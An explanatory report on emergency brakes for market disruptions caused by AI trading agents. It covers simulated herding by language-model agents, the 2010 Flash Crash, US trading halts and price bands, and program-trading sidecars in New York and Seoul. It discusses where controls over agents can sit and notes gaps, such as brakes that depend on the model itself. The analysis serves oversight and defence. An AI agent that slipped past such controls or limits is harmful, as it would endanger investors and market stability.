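# Emergency pauses and throttles for disruption caused by automated AI agents

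## How AI agents could disrupt a market, and what a brake can act on

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as orders or payments, without a person approving each one. During 2026, retail brokers began to let customers give agents a funded account to trade in, and at least one broker also offers agents a payment card. If agents watch the same news and run on the same few models, many could sell, buy or pay within minutes of each other. An emergency brake is any measure that stops, limits or slows automated activity during such a disruption. The idea is much older than AI agents. Stock exchanges halt trading after steep falls, funds bar withdrawals when too many investors want to leave, and trading firms keep switches that cut off their own software.

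The word "agent" is older than the current AI products. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses it for any active software component that fulfils a function, even the controller of a heating system. Some of these components are deterministic, while others are probabilistic, which means that nobody can predict the outcome of their actions. Software that leaves its decisions to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is probabilistic. A conventional trading program applies rules that its programmers wrote, whereas an agent built on a language model reads headlines, prices and account data as text and produces a decision from them.

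### From a signal to an order

An order begins with a signal, which may be a headline, a price move or a scheduled check of the market. The agent's software puts the signal, recent prices and current holdings into a prompt and sends it to the model, which often runs on an AI company's servers. The model returns an instruction. For example, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three models for one order at a time, giving buy, sell or hold and a number of shares in a fixed format that other software can read. The agent then passes the order to a broker, which sends it to an exchange or another venue to be matched with a buyer or seller.

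One round of this can be slow by the standards of electronic trading. Wang and Saxena measured about 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents, an open-source design.

Most retail brokers connect agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. Chmiel (2026) explains in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* that the broker opens its trading functions once and then accepts whichever model a client prefers. The US retail broker Robinhood used the protocol when it opened to customers' own agents in May (Robinhood, 2026). The agent gets a separate account and can spend only the money the customer deposits there. The customer sees a live feed of the agent's trades and can disconnect it with a tap.

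Purchases work in a similar way. The agent compares prices, picks an item and pays with a virtual card, within a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer chooses whether to approve each purchase and can delete the card at any time.

Each of these controls affects only one customer and works only when that customer is watching. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and says it does not supervise or monitor the outside agents that customers connect.

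### Why timing can matter more than volume

Suppose 400 agents each hold 300 shares of one company, 120,000 shares in all, and every agent decides to sell. Suppose also that buyers will take 12,000 shares a minute at about the current price.

If the agents offer 120,000 shares over forty minutes, 3,000 reach the market each minute. Buyers could take four times as many, so the price barely moves. If the agents offer the same 120,000 shares within four minutes, 30,000 arrive each minute and 18,000 of them find no buyer. After four minutes, 72,000 shares are still waiting, and buyers would need another six minutes to take them. Sellers who will not wait have to accept less, and the price drops until it attracts new buyers.

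Wang and Saxena simulated a market with more realistic buyers. Their stock is worth $100, and traders who know this buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below that. One large seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The price should therefore stop falling at about $97.50, where buyers take 200 shares a second, and in the simulation it fell by 2.6%. They then replaced the large seller with 400 agents with 300 shares each and gave the agents a fake headline about an accounting investigation. The agents' orders all arrived within one 240-second cycle, and the price fell by about 9.6%. Without agents, such a headline lowers the price by only 0.1%.

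Speed alone explains much of the difference. Selling 120,000 shares evenly over 240 seconds means selling 500 a second, which the same buyers would absorb at about $6.25 below value. The rest is probably because each agent in the simulation sells its whole position in a single order, and each share sold moves the price further once the market has become volatile. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had already sold near the bottom and lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with investors who did nothing.

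The simulated stock is thinly traded, and a large company's shares would absorb 120,000 sales far more easily. But the simulation also makes the optimistic assumption that buyers never doubt the stock is worth $100. Real buyers who see a sudden fall may stop buying until they know the reason.

No agent in this story malfunctions in the ordinary sense. Selling on news of an accounting investigation can be a sensible choice for a single investor. Darius and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from the parts alone. They point out that a system can produce a bad result even when every part behaves well. Testing agents one by one would therefore not reveal the problem.

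### The kinds of brake

Six kinds of brake recur across stock markets, banking, power grids and online shops. The last column of the table shows how each would apply to the 400 agents that try to sell within four minutes.

| Brake | What it is | Effect on the 400 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A rule that stops or limits activity for everyone in a market once a measurement crosses a threshold | After a fall of, say, 5%, all trading stops, for people as well as agents; unsold shares wait |
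| Price band | A range around a recent price outside which trades may not take place | Sales continue down to the lower edge of the band and no further |
| Kill switch | A control that stops one system or firm from acting and can cancel its unexecuted orders | One operator's agents stop; everyone else's go on selling |
| Throttle | A limit on how many orders, requests or payments may pass in a given time | At 40 orders a minute, the sales take ten minutes and match what buyers can absorb |
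| Withdrawal gate | A temporary bar on taking money out of a fund or account | The sales go through, but the proceeds stay where they are |
| Randomised delay | A wait of random length before each device or agent acts | With waits of up to 36 minutes, the sales spread over about forty |

Only the throttle and the randomised delay directly address the bunching of orders. A circuit breaker gives time for new buyers to arrive or for somebody to expose the headline as a fake, but the 400 agents will still sell when trading resumes unless their decisions have changed.

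A stop-loss order can speed up a price fall, even though it looks like a brake. It automatically sells a holding when the price drops to a set level, so each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When Wang and Saxena gave their simulated agents stop-losses at 3%, the price ended down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. A 3% limit that only barred the agent from further trading caused no such collapse.

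### Where a brake can sit

The nearest place for a brake is the agent itself, as an instruction in its prompt or a rule in its code. A brake that relies on the model has to wait for the model to respond, and it fails whenever the model misreads the situation. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes a way to halt trading without first consulting the model. Seven of the designs have published code, none of which enforces a limit on holdings independently of the model. However, these are research prototypes, and a company that deploys one can add its own limits.

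The operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, can place a brake between the model and the market, as professional firms already do. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry-run Financial Markets Standards Board, lists price collars, maximum order sizes and position limits. These controls sit outside the AI layer, so an order has to pass them whatever the model's output. A broker can run the same checks for retail customers. The weakness is that each firm sees only its own orders and cannot tell that 399 others are sending the same one.

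Model providers can observe more of the agents, but they have a poor view of the market. Chmiel counted ten brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, and nine of them listed Anthropic's Claude as a supported model. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users of Robinhood's newer built-in agents choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. A provider could in principle slow or refuse trading requests across many brokers at once. It could not recall orders that brokers had already received, and refusing all requests would also block agents that were about to buy.

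The venue (an exchange, a shop or a platform) can see and stop every order it receives, whether from an agent or a person. Payment systems can decline or delay transfers, which matters more for purchases and bank withdrawals than for share prices. The state can order any of the others to act, but an official decision that takes an hour is too slow to stop a four-minute sale. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised the idea of market-wide guardrails against faulty AI models (Breeden, 2026).

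### How far agents are in use

Robinhood publishes the most detailed figures for retail trading. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July 2026. By 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported, more than 150,000 customers had opened one, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, counting both trades and look-ups of market data. Agentic accounts held over $250 million, or about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to a transcript of the company's October earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

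$250 million divided among 150,000 Robinhood customers is about $1,700 each. The 400 simulated agents held $30,000 each, or $12 million in total. About 7,000 average Robinhood accounts would all have to be invested in the same thinly traded stock to sell $12 million of it.

Not every such account trades unattended. Chmiel's survey separates products that can only read an account, products that draft orders for the client to approve, and products that trade alone inside a walled-off account. Interactive Brokers, with 4.75 million customer accounts, sends each order from an agent to a review tab. Robinhood's built-in agents ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns the setting off. No product in the survey lets an agent withdraw or move a client's money, so agents could not start a rush of withdrawals through these products.

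Professional trading firms use autonomous AI less than the retail products suggest. FMSB found in February 2026 that firms mostly use AI under human supervision in small modules of larger systems, for instance to forecast prices or choose a venue. It also found that trading between autonomous AI systems was "not yet a reality". Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but her speech cites the FMSB review for this, so it is not independent evidence. The review drew on discussions with the firms themselves. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes agents at its member firms as moving from discussion into early practical deployment.

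There is less evidence on shopping. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, while people still made the payments. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment too, and adoption may well have grown since.

No regulator or exchange appears to have traced a market disruption to AI agents. Two company blogs describe such events, but no official source confirms either account, so neither is usable as evidence. BlockEden.xyz's *The February Wick* (2026) attributes a three-second crash in a cryptocurrency market to about 15,000 agents running variants of one trading model. CallSphere's *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident* claims that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, blamed agents for a 2.3% fall in the S&P 500 share index on 11 March 2026. The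 second account is also implausible, because a fall of that size would wipe out at least hundreds of billions of dollars, while the post mentions a loss of $500 million among mid-sized technology companies.

Official concern has so far been about possible future harm. The OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, classed autonomous trading AI as a hazard that had not yet caused an incident. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Demand SEC Oversight of AI Trading Agents* (2026) records that a group of Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC in June 2026 about potential risks to investors and market integrity. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because agents control so little money that we would expect a year without an incident whether or not they tend to trade in the same direction.

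### Six questions to ask of any brake

Evidence about brakes therefore has to come mostly from older kinds of automation and from simulations. Six questions make such different cases comparable.

1. What sets the brake off? The trigger may be a measurement and a threshold, or a person's decision. A sensitive trigger risks a false halt, in which the brake comes on when there was nothing to stop. A threshold that everyone knows can also produce a magnet effect: people hurry to sell or withdraw as it nears, for fear of being locked in.
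2. What does it stop? A brake may cover everyone or only automated orders, and it may block new orders while those already in the queue go ahead.
3. How fast does it act? The 400 agents finish in four minutes.
4. Who decides, both to apply the brake and to lift it?
5. How does activity restart? If 72,000 unsold shares are still in the queue when trading resumes, they arrive together. If the venue has cancelled those orders, the agents have to decide again, perhaps with better information.
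6. What does the evidence show? A price that recovers after a halt proves little by itself, since the price in Wang and Saxena's simulation also recovered within minutes when no brake was in place. The useful comparison is with the same shock and no brake, which simulations can supply and real markets seldom do.

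## The 2010 Flash Crash and the US trading halts that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Automated programs reacting to one another played a large part in this Flash Crash, which led to the present form of both main US trading halts. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated the crash and reconstructed the afternoon almost second by second. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their findings.

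### From 2:32 to 2:45

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that is traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its price follows the index, so an investor who fears a fall can sell E-Minis and keep their shares. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled markets that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

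At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual selling with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

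High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much, bought many of the first contracts. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund company's program sold faster because it measured volume. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which made share prices fall too.

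The worst fifteen seconds began at 2:45:13. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought, even though the high volume made the market look busy. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

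### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Terrence Duffy, the executive chairman of CME's parent company, explained the mechanism to the Senate two weeks later in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). The software detects chains of stop-loss orders and pauses trading, without needing human approval, when a chain would move the price by more than six points. In this case, a 150-contract stop-loss order executed at 1,062 index points and pushed the price to 1,060.25. That set off further stops down to 1,059, where another 150-contract stop drove the price to 1,056. More stops remained below that price.

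During the pause nothing traded, but traders could enter, change and cancel orders. They could not enter new market orders, which accept any price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the E-Mini had climbed to 1,097.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally. The timing fits, and the regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. Their figures also show that the pause did not stop the large seller. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before the pause. Prices rose during this later selling because buyers had returned.

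It is hard to tell whether the pause brought buyers back, because a price that had fallen 5% in under five minutes might have attracted them anyway. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, began to recover at about the same moment without a pause of its own, but this is weak evidence that the pause was unnecessary, because traders who deal in both SPY and the E-Mini keep the two prices together. The recovery was incomplete. According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting*, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

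Five seconds was enough because the likely buyers were other fast programs and people already watching. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well on the day but might be too short after major news. Five seconds would be too short for AI agents like those in Wang and Saxena's simulation, which need about 240 seconds for each decision.

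### Why single shares went on falling

Many individual shares began to crash while the E-Mini was recovering. Trading firms had built their systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were errors, how much their firm could lose, and whether exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse prices or traded by hand, and a significant number withdrew completely. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses and withdrawals removed most of the buyers for some shares.

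Orders to sell at any price were then filled against stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as one cent that market makers post because the rules require them to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from retail customers' orders, including stop-loss orders. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled all these trades after the close. Most securities were back at reasonable prices by about 3:00, so a market can recover from a crash of this kind without a general halt, though the crash still does damage.

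Slowing trading at a single venue did not contain the fall either. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share after a sharp move. The mechanism took effect for the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, and at 2:47:54 Accenture shares traded at one cent. Duffy believed that orders had gone around the NYSE to venues with fewer buyers. He had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges, but the order of events supports his account.

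A market-wide halt also existed, but the crash did not trigger it. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, and the halt required a fall of 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have been enough, because the threshold rose to 20% after 2:30 p.m.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause, across all US venues, for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. It later banned stub quotes. Because such a pause begins only after the extreme trade has happened, the regulators' staff were already considering price bands, which would block the trade itself.

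### Limit Up-Limit Down

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rule replaced the 2010 pause. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how the rule works now.

Two central data processors set each share's reference price at the mean price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. They update it only when the new mean differs from it by at least 1%, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last change. The day's first reference price is the opening price on the exchange that lists the share, or the previous close if the share doesn't trade at the opening.

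The band extends the same distance above and below the reference price. Its width depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and the more actively traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
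| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In the last 25 minutes, they double in width for all Tier 1 securities and for Tier 2 securities priced at $3 or less.

A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25 may trade within 5% of that price, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the five-minute mean falls to $24.80, a change of only 0.8%, the band stays where it is. If the mean falls to $24.60, a change of 1.6%, the band moves to between $23.37 and $25.83.

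Now suppose that bad news arrives while the bottom of the band is still $23.75, and the lowest asking price falls to that level. The share enters a limit state for 15 seconds, during which trading can continue inside the band. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 in that time, or the sellers cancel, there is no pause. Otherwise the listing exchange must declare a five-minute pause at every US venue.

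Trading restarts with an auction. The listing exchange collects buy and sell orders and looks for a single price at which to match them, so the first trade after a pause does not depend on whose order arrives first. Exchanges limit the auction price to a range called a collar. If the orders would match outside the collar, the exchange can extend the auction to give more buyers or sellers time to respond. An agent that needs 240 seconds to make a decision can make only one new decision in five minutes.

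Because the band follows the market, the rule pauses trading for sudden price moves but not for steady ones. If a share loses 1% a minute and its trades are spread evenly, its five-minute mean is only about 2.5% above the current price, and the delay in updating the reference price adds perhaps another 1.5%. The share never reaches the edge of a 5% band, and it can lose nearly a fifth of its value in 20 minutes without a pause. If AI agents' sales were spread out in this way, only the market-wide halt might stop trading.

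Pauses are routine, averaging about 43 per trading day in 2025. The operating committee counted 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses. Only one limit state in nine became a pause, so the 15-second wait filters out most brief gaps. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more. The committee, which represents the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the bands need no adjustment. Its figures do not show how many pauses were false halts, or how prices would have moved without them.

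The rule can also leave a share in a straddle state, which has no time limit. In the $25 example, this happens if the best bid is $23.50 and the best offer is $26.00, because nobody may sell to the highest bidder at a price outside the band. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017), prepared by consultants, covered 2014 to 2016 and found 141 straddle states a day that lasted at least five minutes. More than three quarters of them had no trades. The listing exchange may declare a pause to resolve a straddle state, but none had done so by late 2016. Most of the shares affected trade so thinly that a pause might not have produced a buyer either.

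### The market-wide halt

The market-wide trading halt predates the Flash Crash. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6%, and in 1988 the exchanges agreed to halt trading simultaneously after very large falls. They have since changed the thresholds several times. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading and investment firms, traces this history.

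Trading halted under the rule for the first time on 27 October 1997. The Dow was down 4.54%, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff saw little sign that buyers were running out. When trading resumed half an hour later, prices fell further, and 24 minutes after that a second halt closed the market for the day. The staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. Many in the industry suspected that the closeness of the thresholds had added to the selling, since anyone who waited risked being locked in until the next morning. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30%, which were too high for the Flash Crash to trigger a halt.

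The present rule dates from 2012 and measures the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close:

- A fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. The 20% halt can happen at any time during the trading day.

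A data processor checks the index every second and sends out the halt message automatically, but halting futures depends on people. Staff at the exchanges open a conference call when a halt looks likely, and CME stops its index futures by hand when it hears the announcement. In March 2020 this took about a minute, during which some 4,400 futures and options contracts traded. That delay is tolerable for a 15-minute halt, but it is a quarter of the time the 400 simulated agents took to sell everything.

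### 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the new rules came on a Monday morning, when SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, according to the summary of an SEC staff research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index fell by only 5.2%. The index used prices from each share's listing exchange, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. For the rest, the calculation still used Friday's prices. With current prices from all venues, the fall was about 8%, enough for a halt. The index provider later switched to prices from all venues. The rule was not meant to depend on old prices, although a 15-minute halt might have done little good in a market that recovered within minutes.

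Limit Up-Limit Down halted trading more often than expected. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of shares. Trading firms normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying one and selling the other, which is hard when some of the shares are not trading. The late openings at the NYSE therefore probably contributed to the swings in ETF prices. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung violently, even though all its shares had opened on time.

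Two SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy (2016), looked for other causes in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, comparing 231 ETFs that paused with 695 that did not. They sorted the funds into quarters by several measures. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume was seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders was five times as likely to pause as the one that lost the least. The largest gap was between the funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 and those that moved least with it, with the first group 21 times as likely to pause. A fund's size and its usual trading volume in dollars did not predict pauses.

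One reason the two economists suggest is that investors in a hurry to leave the whole market sell the funds that represent it. AI agents given the same instruction to reduce risk might well choose the same few funds, which would concentrate the pauses in products that are normally among the easiest to sell.

Pausing trading in a fund also helps less when the prices of the shares it holds are still unstable. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reported a complaint that five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to find a stable price, so that some thinly traded shares and funds halted again soon after reopening. Longer pauses would also have a drawback, since nobody can sell a paused fund or use its price to value anything else.

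The exchanges changed the reference price instead. Until July 2016, if a security opened without a trade, its first reference price of the day was the midpoint between its first bid and offer. That midpoint could be unreasonable when the bid and offer were far apart, so the exchanges replaced it with the previous close. According to the SEC's Cornerstone study, such securities then paused less often but spent more time in long straddle states, when traders could trade against the best bid or the best offer but not both.

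### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt took effect four times within eight trading days as Covid-19 spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% and fell further after trading resumed, but the decline never reached 13%.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
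| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All 9,000-plus securities stopped trading in good time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-by-second swings in quoted prices were unusually large before the halts and afterwards fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The auctions before and after the halts together handled about as many shares as a normal opening auction in January, so the halts do not seem to have driven traders away.

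The evidence that the halts reduced volatility is weaker than it looks. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening. SEC staff had noted after August 2015 that the first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have become somewhat calmer by mid-morning without a halt. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening bell, before most shares in the index had opened on their listing exchange, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed. Only the halt of 18 March interrupted a normal trading day, and the index fell by almost another 3% before it recovered. The Working Group was also judging a rule that its own members had written and operated.

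The evidence on price discovery, the process by which trading arrives at a price that reflects what people know, is mixed. After the halts, more shares hit the upper edge of their Limit Up-Limit Down bands than the lower edge, except on 18 March, when the numbers were similar. This suggests that the reopening auctions often set prices too low. Trading was less likely to pause again in funds whose exchanges extended an auction when the price fell outside a collar, and Nasdaq has since adopted such extensions too.

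A second industry study came from the World Federation of Exchanges, a global trade group, which used detailed data on trades and quotes and announced its results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Investment Executive reported that, on average, returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. However, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so trading soon after a halt cost more.

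The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, though four halts are too few to rule one out. It noted that the index fell by as much as 6.07% on 11 March before turning back, and that on the days with halts the decline went beyond 7% after trading resumed. Neither fact shows whether people hurried to sell as the threshold approached.

CME did change its futures rules. Its overnight price limit had been 5%, and on three of the four days E-Mini prices were stuck there before the stock market opened, so nobody could tell from them whether shares would open 7% down. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7% and began to reopen index futures five minutes before shares during a market-wide halt, to give stock traders a price to go by. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a two-minute pause at night if a contract moves by more than 3.5% within an hour.

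### Bands for overnight trading

In the main change of 2025 and 2026, the SEC allowed several exchanges, including Nasdaq, to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week. Few people trade at night, so a modest number of orders can move prices a long way. AI agents can trade through the night, when most of the customers who are supposed to watch them are asleep.

In August 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges expected to introduce them on 6 December 2026. The bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade before 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher price. A share that closed at $25 and last traded at $24 may therefore trade between $19.20 and $30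 all night. In the daytime, a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25 must stay between $23.75 and $26.25. Bands for low-priced shares have a minimum width in dollars, and bands for funds that multiply an index's movements are wider.

A share that reaches the edge of its overnight band does not pause automatically, as it would after 15 seconds during the day. Staff at the listing exchange may instead decide to halt it, for example when orders keep arriving outside the band, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the session. The pause is not automatic because a reopening auction in the middle of the night might attract too few orders to set a sensible price.

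No price bands apply between 4 a.m., when the overnight bands end, and 9:30 a.m., when the daytime bands begin. The exchanges left this gap on purpose, because companies often publish results before the opening and prices need room to adjust. During the gap, many AI agents may also read the same announcement at once, with no price band to limit their trades. The exchanges will collect data on the first months of overnight trading before they propose permanent rules.

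## Halts for computer-placed orders only: New York and Seoul

Market-wide halts and price bands apply to people and computers alike. Two exchanges have also tried to hold back only computer-placed orders while other trading continues. The New York Stock Exchange began doing this in 1988 and gave up in 2007. The Korea Exchange in Seoul still does it, and from January to late November 2026 it used its rule on the main market more often than in the previous 24 years combined. Both exchanges were targeting program trading, in which a computer sends orders for many shares at once. An exchange that wanted to pause AI agents would face most of the same difficulties.

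### The New York sidecar

Many people blamed program trading for deepening the crash of October 1987. The NYSE responded with Rule 80A, a set of restrictions that the SEC first approved in April 1988. One of them, the sidecar, put program orders into a separate queue for five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) sets out the steps:

1. The main S&P 500 futures contract falls 12 points below its previous close before 3:25 p.m.
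2. For the next five minutes, the exchange diverts program traders' market orders into an electronic file for each share in the index.
3. The exchange pairs the buy and sell orders in each file to see how many are left over on one side.
4. After five minutes, it reports the surplus to the share's specialist, the trader who runs the market in that share, and the orders can go ahead. If there are too few orders on the other side, trading in the share halts.

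Suppose programs send orders to sell 120,000 shares of one company and to buy 50,000. Pairing the orders leaves only 70,000 shares that need other buyers, and the specialist learns this before any of the orders trade. Without the sidecar, the sell orders might push the price down before the buy orders arrive.

For the rest of the day, brokers also could not enter certain stop orders, a kind that later contributed to the Flash Crash. They could still enter stop orders of up to 2,099 shares for individuals who had instructed them directly.

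The NYSE dropped the sidecar in 1999. It told the SEC that few program orders had arrived while a sidecar was in effect, so the restriction seemed unnecessary. SEC staff had also studied the market's fall on 27 October 1997, the day of the first market-wide halts, and found that the sidecar had no discernible effect on it.

This evidence is thin. The staff finding covers a single day. The lack of program orders could mean that the sidecar was useless, or that traders expected the delay and waited, which is roughly the purpose of a pause. They may instead have sold in other ways, since the sidecar applied only to market orders sent through the exchange's automated system. The 12-point trigger had also become far more sensitive, falling from more than 4% of the S&P 500 in 1988 to about 1% by early 1999.

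### The collar on index arbitrage

Rule 80A lasted longer as a limit on index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between the prices of index futures and the shares in the index. If futures fall first, as they did in the Flash Crash, an arbitrage firm buys futures and sells shares, which spreads the fall to the shares.

The NYSE proposed the limit in February 1990, after another market plunge in October 1989 caused public outrage. According to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*, most of the letters the SEC received asked it to reject the proposal. The limit still took effect that year.

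The collar, as traders called it, slowed index arbitrage without stopping it. It applied once the Dow had moved 50 points from its previous close. After a fall, firms could enter index arbitrage sales only as "sell plus" orders, which may not push the price down. If a share has just slipped from $50.01 to $50.00, a sell-plus order has to wait for a buyer at $50.01 or more, but if the share has just risen to $50.00, the order can trade at that price. After a 50-point rise, index arbitrage purchases likewise could not push the price up. The exchange lifted the collar when the Dow came back to within 25 points of the previous close, and could impose it again the same day.

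As the Dow rose, a 50-point move shrank from about 2% of the index in 1990 to about 0.6% in 1998, so the collars were triggered more often. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007) lists 9 collars in 1993 and 366 in 1998, more than one per trading day. In 1999 the exchange replaced the 50-point threshold with one of 2%, which would have produced only 42 collars in 1998. There was one collar in 2004 and 2005 combined, and there were 15 in the first ten months of 2007.

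The NYSE then repealed the rule. It argued that the collar neither reduced nor increased volatility, and that markets were as likely to reverse direction without it. It also noted that index arbitrage was only one of many computerised strategies. The SEC had made a similar point in 1999, when it questioned singling out the one strategy that keeps share and futures prices in line.

The NYSE's filing includes no measurements to support its claim about volatility. In 1999 CME had cited two academic studies against the rule, one by Harris, Sofianos and Shapiro (1994) on program trading and intraday volatility, and one by Overdahl and McMillan (1998) on the collar's effect on trading costs and arbitrage. But CME was hardly neutral, because it ran the futures market that the collar partly cut off from the shares. The fund manager Neuberger Berman, by contrast, predicted that a wider threshold would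 bring more arbitrage and much more volatility. The 1999 change removed most of the collars at once, which created a good opportunity to compare volatility before and after, but the exchange's case for repeal eight years later contains no such comparison.

### The Korean sidecar

South Korea introduced its sidecar in 1996 to keep sharp moves in index futures from spreading to shares through program trading. On the main market, whose index is the KOSPI, the sidecar now begins when KOSPI 200 futures have been up or down by at least 5% for one minute (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). On the Kosdaq, a second market, futures must move by at least 6% and the market's index by at least 3% in the same direction.

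The exchange then suspends program orders to sell shares for five minutes if the market is falling, or program orders to buy them if it is rising. Programs can still trade in the other direction. Individual investors' ordinary orders and all futures trading continue.

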